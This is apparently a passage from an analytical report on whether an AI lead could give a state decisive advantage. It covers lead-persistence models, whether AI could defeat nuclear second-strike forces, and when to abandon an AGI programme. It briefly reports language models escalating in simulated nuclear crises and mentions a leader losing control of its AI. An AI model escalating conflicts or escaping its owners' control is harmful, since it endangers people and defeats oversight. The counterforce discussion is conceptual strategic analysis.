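The product of the two decay rates must exceed the product of the two feedbacks. If it does not, even a tiny lead grows.

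When hardware is scarce, the leader's learning depends on the hardware gap. Reinvested income slows the decay of that gap from s to s − μ, and the same reasoning gives

p × (s − μ) > β × μ

In the appendix, Sytsma derives both conditions from the full equations. The derivation also requires that the gaps do not grow on average by themselves and that a hardware shortage restrains deployment. The cases below with positive p meet these extra requirements.

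Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of numbers. In the "scaling wall" case, where technical progress brings little further advantage, all three decay rates are 0.25, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01. In the "stable gap" case, the decay rates are 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

| Case | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 > 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 > 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | Fades |
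| Stable gap | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 < 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 > 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | Fades only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 < 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 < 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | The technology gap widens itself | The technology gap widens itself | Grows |

At the scaling wall, the slowest part of the lead halves about every four years. In the stable gap, the lead takes about 32 years to halve, so officials who watched it for a decade could easily mistake it for permanent. It fades only because the leader lacks the hardware to use all the AI it wants. With ample hardware, the lead would double about every five years.

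In the flywheel case, rivals copy the technology quickly and AI is only as productive as a human worker, but the lead still grows because the leader learns so much from using AI. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that leads fade. It requires very high values of β and ρ, for which there is no historical evidence.

### The simulation

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with numbers drawn at random. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with investment that responded either quickly or slowly. About 21 per cent of runs converged, meaning they met the conditions for the lead to fade. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining 28 per cent diverged mathematically, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

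Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology gains, and nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware. The extreme runs with self-reinforcing gains took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer. That is much slower than the sudden advantage Aschenbrenner expects, and it would give rivals years to respond.

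A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. With fast investment, the share of runs with extreme outcomes rose from 46 per cent for a three-month head start to 62 per cent for a two-year one. A crash programme that gave its sponsor an extra year would therefore not make a fading lead permanent unless it also changed the feedbacks.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the growth rate of the technology gap, which is −p in the equations above, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing gains built in from the start. With the other ranges he used, every such run must diverge, so the 96 per cent partly reflects his choice of range for the growth rate.

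About 78 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing gains became extreme. Of the runs without them, about 5 per cent became extreme and more than half converged. With a 20 per cent chance of self-reinforcing gains and nothing else changed, about 20 per cent of all runs would become extreme and about 45 per cent would converge.

The ranges for β and ρ also matter. Sytsma drew both evenly from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence to narrow them. At the midpoints, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest product of decay rates he allowed (0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11). A typical draw therefore fails the test for ample hardware even without self-reinforcing gains. Wide ranges are reasonable for his stated purpose, which is to find patterns under great uncertainty.

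The follower can sometimes stop the process. Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and learning that began once the leader was five times richer than the follower. A medium-strength version prevented the extreme outcome in 68 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing gains, but only 6 per cent of cases with them. Acting earlier generally worked better.

### What the model leaves out

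Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If people remain necessary for some of the work, adding AI brings diminishing benefits while AI is still a small part of the economy. An appendix shows that this can change the speed and size of a divergence but does not rule one out. He also assumes that AI does what its owners intend. A leader that lost control of its AI, or kept it idle for fear of losing control, would not collect the income his model depends on.

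The equations set no limit on how large a lead can become. If the technology gap adds to its own growth at a rate of 0.1 and nothing else happens, a leader with AI twice as good as its rival's has AI about 170 times as good after 20 years. At 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, the ratio after 20 years has more than 6,000 digits. Real software has limits, and Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could settle at a very large but finite size. The model is more useful for judging whether a small lead starts to grow than how large it becomes.

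The model also has only two blocs, with no alliances and no explicit trade in goods and services. Gaps close at constant rates, so the model cannot represent a spy copying a system's weights overnight. For a state that fears theft, this omission makes a lead look safer than it is.

### If the leader's progress stalls

A leader can stall alone or together with everyone else. If American progress stopped while Chinese developers continued to add chips as before, they would catch up in about seven months at their present pace. But they would probably slow down because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that could not follow the United States suggests that catching up would then take 13 or 14 months.

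Keeping models secret also slows followers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A secret state programme would give rivals no models to distil, so it could stall for somewhat longer than a commercial laboratory before losing its lead, provided nobody stole its work.

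If AI plateaus everywhere, followers can catch up because the leader is no longer advancing. In Sytsma's model, a complete plateau would mean that using AI no longer teaches the leader how to improve it. Without that feedback, the lead would fade whether hardware was ample or scarce. A lead can survive diminishing returns, however, if the leader still learns from use faster than rivals can copy its improvements.

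A stalled leader could stay richer for some time after its rivals' AI had become as good as its own. At the decay rates Sytsma uses, a lead in deployment takes two to eight years to halve once nothing adds to it. A government could use those years to adopt AI more widely at home, but it would be relying on a shrinking economic lead.

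## Whether superior AI could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

Even a lasting lead in AI would not give a state a decisive strategic advantage if its rivals could still destroy its cities. Whether such a lead could be decisive therefore depends largely on whether better AI can overcome nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar claim from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares a nation that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

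Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When two states both have it, neither can attack the other without risking its own destruction, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. A state with superior AI might try to disarm its rival by destroying the weapons, blocking the order to fire them or shooting down the missiles. Or it might leave the rival armed and try to coerce it, outgrow it or subvert its politics. Success at one would not guarantee success at the others.

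### What a disarming strike requires

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic. He lists six things the attacker must do at the same time:

- prevent or outrun a launch on warning, in which the rival fires as soon as its sensors detect an attack;
- find and destroy every missile submarine;
- find and destroy every mobile launcher;
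- hit every hardened silo almost directly;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. He expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm all other nuclear states at once. Even if the United States could disarm China, it would still face Russia's much larger arsenal.

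### A hundred warheads

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence improves these odds. If the attacker can also intercept 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, each of the original 100 has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is about 61 per cent.

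These figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one unexpected countermeasure could protect many launchers. The table keeps the average chance of destroying a warhead at 95 per cent, assumes no missile defence, and changes only how the outcomes are linked.

| | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that more than 10 survive |
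|---|---|---|---|
| Every warhead independent | 5 | 0.6% | 1% |
| Five submarines with 20 warheads each | 5 | 77% | 23% |
| A 10% chance of a hidden countermeasure | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| One tracking system decides everything | 5 | 95% | 5% |

In the third row, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead if there is no hidden countermeasure and a 59 per cent chance if there is one. In the last row, the strike destroys either every warhead or none.

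As the table shows, a single breakthrough could make many parts of a disarming strike succeed together. This weakens the argument, often made by sceptics, that such a strike must fail because thousands of things have to go right. But shared causes also make failure worse, and in the last row a failed strike leaves the rival with all 100 warheads. The attacker cannot rehearse the strike, so it cannot easily find out which row describes its situation. The rival can also keep several kinds of weapon so that they do not all share the same weakness. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers, and a new way of finding submarines would not help an enemy find aircraft.

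*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is negligible and π is 0.6 per cent, victory must be worth about 170 times the damage from retaliation. At 33 per cent it must be worth twice the damage, and at 95 per cent only about a twentieth of it. The formula treats all retaliation as equally damaging, although 100 warheads would do far more damage than five. The paper uses it to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the winner would dominate absolutely and the loser could not retaliate. A Lowy Institute article also assumes a winner-takes-all race, and similarly concludes that the logic of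 mutual assured destruction would no longer hold with AGI. Because both arguments rest on that assumption, neither can settle whether AI would defeat a second strike.

Strategists also disagree about whether a few surviving weapons would matter. Most academic deterrence theorists think that even a small retaliation would make victory meaningless. American policy has long included "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that could destroy most of a rival's weapons would make threats against it more credible, even if a perfect strike remained impossible.

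### Submarines and mobile missiles

The best-known sceptics are Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, though very fast progress could change that. They made their argument in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and discussed it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

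Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and find every submarine at once, because any one it missed may carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar and laser satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines between sightings. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have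 little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number.

The rival could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines from decoys, or keep its fleet in protected waters close to home. James Fearon mentions a suggestion to station missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal and Superior, beyond the reach of hostile navies. His chapter on the nuclear question appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published in September 2025 by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

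History partly supports both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It was never good enough at tracking them to carry out a disarming strike. But the Soviet Union took years to adapt, so even feasible countermeasures may arrive late.

Mobile missiles are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Speed matters because a launcher moves after each sighting. On open ground, cutting the time since the last sighting from an hour to six minutes shrinks the area where the launcher could be a hundredfold. Unclassified models usually assume that the attacker would bombard this whole area,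 so a smaller area means it would need many fewer warheads.

The same geometry helps the rival, because launchers that drive twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Decoys, tunnels and netting over roads are cheap, and the rival does not need advanced AI to use them. In a crisis it could attack satellites to create gaps in coverage. It could also build more missiles, which FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) identifies as a cause of arms races.

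### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defence would not need a perfect first strike, because it could intercept the missiles that survived. The defence would have about half an hour to detect those missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

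Aschenbrenner expects an industrial explosion in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale makes a similar argument about costs. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker on every exchange. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker spends more.

However, that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. His evidence alone supports a smaller reduction still. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for about another fifth. If AI made both free, the companies would still have roughly a third to a half of their costs, including materials, components and physical work. Pimpale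 replies that much of this remaining spending also pays for engineering labour. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on such components could be large, but a tenfold reduction would require them across nearly the whole system.

The rival can also avoid the defences with manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, or with weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit and approach from an unexpected direction. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defence cannot stop. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. AI might catch most smugglers, but Fearon does not see how it could be guaranteed to catch them all. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in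 the Age of AGI* (2025), a weak state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory.

### Attacks on command systems

An attacker that could not destroy the weapons might still stop the order to fire them. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and communications links. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and the hardest to assess.

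A cyber attack would probably disable a rival's communications only temporarily. The rival could still retaliate once it repaired them, unless the attacker had already destroyed its weapons or overthrown its government. The attacker would also need hidden access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, perhaps for a long period, and discovery could start the war it was preparing for. It could test its software only on a model of the target, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system.

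The rival could disconnect its systems from outside networks, keep codes on paper and use its own AI to find weaknesses. It could also prepare to retaliate without orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for a commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Goldstein and Salib think frightened states might adopt more such systems or let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. These measures would help preserve deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

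### Industrial output and the time to respond

The dominance argument could hold even if none of these methods works perfectly, because an AI-run economy might build the satellites, drones and interceptors at the same time, and faster than the rival could counter them. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of tiny autonomous drones attacking the rival's nuclear forces.

Fearon doubts that invention would turn into usable military power so quickly. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, supply chains, training and thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Chessen and Martell (2025) make a related argument in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in *Lawfare*. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields, rather than a "wonder weapon" whose existence would bring decisive advantage. The country that applied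 it most widely would then gain more than the one that invented it first.

This is a good objection to the idea that a state would win just by reaching AGI first. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI to design the weapons and run the factories. A general-purpose technology can still produce a decisive weapon, and Chessen and Martell do not examine whether AI could find submarines or stop missiles.

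The rival may also adapt slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up technological development, a rival that relies on such slow programmes could fall behind before it has replaced any of its weapons.

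The outcome therefore depends on whether the leader can build and deploy a disarming force faster than the rival can respond. At the recent pace of progress, Chinese AI is about seven months behind American AI, much less time than either side needs to build submarines or a missile shield. A lead that short could matter only if AI compressed years of construction into months, or if the leader slowed its rival. Even a rival with no advanced AI could still respond with decoys and netting.

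Winter-Levy notes that the rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to respond, but might not notice an algorithm that suddenly enabled the leader to interpret data it was already collecting. Such an algorithm could help most against mobile launchers and least against weapons for which the necessary data did not exist.

### Geist's argument about the fog of war

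Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that even unlimited sensors and extremely good AI could not guarantee a complete picture of a rival's forces. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's two reasons. First, the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Second, to decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the rival is deceiving it, and the data used to build that theory may also be false.

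The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many arrangements of launchers and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. An attacker can use new readings to rule out some arrangements, but has to reconcile those readings with everything already known, and that work can grow faster than any increase in computing power. The calculation could therefore take far too long for an attacker who needs an answer within minutes.

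Lin praises the book but points out that the mathematical result applies to the worst case. Typical cases may be much easier, and computers can often find a nearly optimal answer to a problem they cannot solve exactly. This limits what complexity theory can prove about real submarines. But a nearly complete list of targets is not enough for a disarming strike, and the rival will try to make the attacker's problem as hard as possible. Approximate answers are more useful for damage limitation, in which an attacker accepts that some weapons will survive.

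AI could also help the rival hide its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by improving deception. The rival has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test countermeasures against them, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

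All these objections concern methods that people have already imagined, and a superintelligence might find others. A list of ways to destroy a city written in 1900 would not have included nuclear fission, and a list made today could be just as incomplete. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI may invent methods nobody can anticipate.

Fearon compares some versions of this argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. If a hypothetical AI can defeat every countermeasure because it is superintelligent, no evidence about submarines or missiles can affect the conclusion. He adds that racing to build such an AI would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

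Fearon looks for limits that would apply to any AI. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose where to attack by tossing a coin in private, it could not predict the choice before the order went out. Nor could it reliably forecast a war that depends on countless events it cannot observe. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control or blackmail the people in charge of the nuclear weapons, because it would then not need to find the weapons.

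The Calvinball objection shows that nobody can plan a defence against unlimited powers, but not that unlisted weapons are unlikely. The possibility of such weapons is a reason to consider the conversion claim more probable than the known methods alone would suggest, though how much more is unclear. Goldstein and Salib warn that people often underestimate how much AI could change, and also often assume that it could do anything.

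In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described analysts as still divided over whether AI will threaten second-strike forces. Researchers in the RAND and Perry World House collection also differ in what concerns them most. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, while Miles Brundage worries more about the speed of the race. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

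### Whether leaders would use the capability

Lalwani doubts that an American president would believe without question an AI system that reported it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on its advice. An untested first strike would be an extreme case of what Horowitz (2026) calls "trust gaps", periods in which the performance of AI and people's confidence in it diverge.

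Pimpale thinks that better missiles could reduce the moral and political obstacles to attacking. Accurate weapons can destroy silos with much smaller explosions and little fallout, which he estimates could lower the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. These smaller explosions would not reduce the deaths in the attacker's own cities if some of the rival's weapons survived.

### Coercing, outgrowing or subverting a rival

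A state might get what it wants without disarming its rival. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A much weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives Washington little power over issues that Moscow considers vital.

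Coercion could still work on less important issues. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with superior AI would become much better at winning proxy wars even if deterrence held. If China won the AI race, for example, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such an advantage could change the world order even if it fell short of domination.

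*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had leading AI models play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks whose results could be observed, and more often escalated. This casts doubt on both nuclear coercion and deterrence, since both depend on threats. The players were language models with no cities to lose, so the result is better evidence about delegating such decisions to AI than about how human leaders would behave.

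A state can also outgrow a rival without being able to control it. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they cannot force its government to give up its nuclear weapons. A state with an enormous economic advantage could still isolate a rival, attract its allies and pay for expensive defences, but it could not safely invade unless those defences worked.

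Political subversion is harder to deter with nuclear weapons, because the victim may not know who is responsible or when an attack began. If an attacker could use AI to win over most of a country's people, that country's arsenal would be almost irrelevant. Fearon considers persuasion on this scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda to cause more distrust and division instead. That could badly weaken a nuclear-armed rival without making it obedient, and could leave its weapons under less reliable control.

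## When to stop if nobody knows whether the goal is reachable

A government may never get proof that a decisive strategic advantage is out of its reach. For a long time, it can't distinguish an impossible aim from one that is slow to achieve, because it sees no success in either case. Economists have modelled how long a sponsor in this position should keep paying. Their models leave out the psychological and political reasons for carrying on, so they show how long a programme could last even under a perfectly rational sponsor.

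### A programme without rivals

In the simplest model, success is a single breakthrough. The aim is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, the breakthrough arrives at a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that it comes given that it has not come yet; otherwise it never comes. The sponsor pays c a year until it succeeds or stops, and success is worth V.

A feasible aim produces t years without success with probability e^(−ht), while an infeasible aim always does. By Bayes' rule, the sponsor's belief that the aim is feasible, after t years without success, is

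belief = p e^(−ht) / (p e^(−ht) + 1 − p)

Another year of work is worth about belief × h × V, where belief is the sponsor's probability that the goal is reachable, h is the chance of success in a year if it is, and V is the value of success. The sponsor should stop when this falls to c, the cost of a year's work. It does not need to look further ahead, because its belief falls with each year that passes without success, so a programme that is not worth its cost this year will be worth even less next year.

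Suppose that p = 0.5, h = 0.2, V = 100 and c = 2. The sponsor stops when its belief reaches 2 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.10. The belief falls from 0.50 to 0.27 in five years and reaches 0.10 after about 11. The general formula for the stopping time is

t = (1/h) × ln[ p/(1 − p) × (hV − c)/c ]

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Belief at which the sponsor stops | Years until it stops |
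|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| Prize of 300 | 0.03 | 16.8 |
| Yearly cost of 4 | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| Starting belief of 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Starting belief of 0.57 | 0.10 | 12.4 |
| Hazard rate of 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| Hazard rate of 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.1 |

Tripling the prize delays the stopping time by only about six years, because that time depends on the logarithm of the prize. A tenfold increase delays it by only 12. A sponsor who hopes to dominate the world may consider the prize enormous, but should still stop eventually if the prize is finite.

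The starting beliefs of 0.14 and 0.57 are the illustrative probabilities worked out earlier for the whole feasibility premise. The higher one is for someone who thinks even a short lead would be decisive. Sponsors with these two beliefs would stop more than ten years apart, even if they agreed on the cost, the prize and the hazard rate.

Programmes last longest when the hazard rate is moderate. If success would come quickly, a few years without it are strong evidence that the aim is infeasible. If success would come very slowly, those years are only weak evidence, but each further year of work is also worth little.

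The rule will sometimes end a programme that would have worked. A feasible programme has about an 11 per cent chance of reaching its eleventh year without success. One in ten programmes that stop under this rule has a feasible aim, which is what a belief of 0.10 means. A rival's later success therefore does not necessarily show that a state decided badly when it gave up.

A sponsor can also spend less without stopping. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that choose how much to invest without knowing how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their investment and may leave the race. A sponsor can therefore reasonably cut its budget after disappointing results, even while it still thinks the aim is possible.

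### What a year without success shows

If the hazard rate is constant, the tenth year of research is no more likely to succeed than the first. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops this assumption and lets a firm's chance of success depend on the knowledge it has built up. Under some conditions in his model, a firm that falls behind works harder to catch up.

Accumulated knowledge also makes early failures less informative. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.04 a year, averaging 0.2 over the first ten years. After five years without success, the sponsor's belief that the goal is reachable is 0.38, compared with 0.27 in the original example, and the sponsor stops after about 12.6 years. For the first year, the expected return is below the cost, so a sponsor who looked only at current returns would never begin. A state that spent three years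 building power stations and data centres would learn little from the lack of a breakthrough in that time.

When to stop also depends on whether the sponsor thinks an aim that can't be reached at the expected pace is impossible or only slower to reach. Suppose the worst case is a hazard rate of 0.05 rather than impossibility. Another year is then worth at least 0.05 × 100 = 5, more than its cost of 2, so the sponsor never stops, however pessimistic it becomes. If the worst-case rate is 0.01, the sponsor stops after about 15 years. Two governments could therefore interpret the same failures very differently, depending on whether they think the aim is hard or impossible.

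Visible partial progress can also change the decision. Suppose the sponsor sets a milestone for the fifth year, which the programme has an 80 per cent chance of reaching if its aim is feasible and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Reaching the milestone doubles the odds that the aim is feasible, and the sponsor continues for about three and a half years beyond the original 11. The chances of missing it are 20 and 60 per cent, so a miss cuts the odds to a third of what they were, and the sponsor stops five and a half years after the programme began. This assumes that the milestone is evidence about feasibility but that reaching it does not speed up the work.

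Reaching a milestone is evidence that the goal is reachable only if the programme would be less likely to get there with an unreachable goal. AI test scores are therefore a poor way to monitor a programme, because they can rise every year even if the state cannot get far enough ahead of its rivals. A lead that widened for several years would be better evidence, and so would a realistic exercise in which AI found nearly all of the state's own hidden submarines.

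The work can also be valuable even if it never reaches the goal. If it produces medicines, software or ordinary weapons worth 1 a year, these cover half the yearly cost. The prospect of a breakthrough then has to justify only the other half, and the programme lasts 14.7 years. If the by-products are worth 2 or more a year, the sponsor has no financial reason to stop, even when it is certain the aim is infeasible.

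However, a programme designed for the by-products might produce them more cheaply. Suppose the ambitious programme costs 2 a year and its by-products are worth 3, but an ordinary programme could supply the same by-products for 1. Only the prospect of reaching the aim can then justify the extra cost of 1. After 14.7 years it no longer does, and the sponsor should redirect the programme to the by-products instead of closing it.

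The stopping point moves again if success can happen more than once. In a 2005 model by Keller, Rady and Cripps, an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which pays out repeatedly at random times if it is good. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) places the model in a literature on "bandits", named after slot machines whose odds the gambler has to learn by playing. The first success is worth more than its own payout because it shows that others will follow.

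*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) gives the stopping point for a version of this model with separate trials. If each trial of a good option costs 2 and has a 0.2 chance of paying 100, and future payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value per period, the agent stops when its estimate of the probability that the option is good falls to 0.023. Starting from 0.5, it gives up after 17 failed trials, compared with 10 if it counted only the payoff from the next trial. A state that expected one breakthrough to open the way to many others would have a similar reason to persist.

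### When a rival is racing too

Suppose two equal programmes pursue the same aim, which is feasible for both or for neither. Each has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year if the aim is feasible, every failure is public, and the loser gets nothing. Together they produce two years' worth of evidence each year, so the belief that the aim is feasible falls to 0.10 in about 5.5 years. By then they have done 11 years of work between them, the same amount as a lone programme would do before stopping, but in half the time.

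A rival's failures are less informative about whether the goal is reachable if the rival uses a different method or has weaker researchers. They also provide little evidence if the rival failed because of its own problems, such as a shortage of chips.

Secrecy can delay pessimism about whether the goal is reachable. If neither side can see the other's results, each learns only from its own failures and continues for 11 years. But this happens only if a success would also stay hidden and would leave the prize open to the other side. If a successful rival would use its advantage immediately, the absence of any such move is public evidence of failure, and both programmes stop after 5.5 years even if their laboratories are completely secret. Secrecy therefore prolongs a race most when a state thinks its rival could have succeeded and be waiting to act.

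States can often see that a rival's programme is still running but not what it has found. Renault and colleagues study this situation. A player who sees the other persist has to consider that the other may have succeeded, so both experiment more than they would if results were public. With the numbers above, two players who share their results make 17 trials between them, while the best total for the pair is 20. When results are private, the total is between 20 and 40, provided neither player chooses at random. If the risky option is bad, both players eventually stop, because each player's own failures come to outweigh the evidence from the other's persistence.

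Some of this may not apply to hostile states. In the model of Renault and colleagues, one player's success does not harm the other, and a player may continue to encourage the other to produce useful information. A hostile state would usually prefer its rival to give up. But if a state keeps spending heavily on its programme, its rival could still think the programme is succeeding, whatever the state intended.

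Fear of a rival's success gives a state another reason to continue. Suppose losing the race would harm a state as much as winning would benefit it, with each valued at 100. If the rival will carry on until it succeeds, the state's own success both wins the prize and prevents the loss, so it is worth 200. The state then continues until its belief that the goal is reachable falls to 0.05. If failures are public, this takes 7.4 years, instead of 5.5 without the fear of losing.

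That result depends on the rival never stopping. If both states have the same beliefs, costs and prizes, and each knows this, neither has reason to continue past 5.5 years. Suppose both planned to stop after 7.4 years. Just before that date, the rival has almost no time left to win, so fear no longer justifies paying for more research, and each state would prefer to stop a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to every planned date after 5.5 years. Fear prolongs the race only if a state believes that its rival is more optimistic or more stubborn, or would secretly continue after claiming to have stopped. Two governments that wrongly believed this about each other would both race for nearly two years longer than either wanted.

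A rival's partial success puts it ahead, but also suggests that the project may be easier than it had seemed, as Choi (1991) points out in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*. Suppose that after three years of failure on both sides, two equal programmes each put the probability that the aim is feasible at 0.23. One then reaches a milestone that doubles the odds of feasibility and also doubles its own hazard rate. If neither side gives up, the other programme's chance of eventually winning rises slightly, from 11.6 to 12.5 per cent, even though it has fallen behind.

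The effect on the follower's next decision is larger. Its expected return from another year rises from 4.6 to 7.5, because that return depends on whether the aim is feasible and very little on who is ahead. A state close to giving up could start spending again after a rival's announcement.

### What models of an AI race assume

Most formal models of an AI race leave out the possibility that nobody can reach the goal. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose R, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

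When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > R

Each country then accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If R is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 16, so the countries race if R is 6 and could agree to hold back if R is 20.

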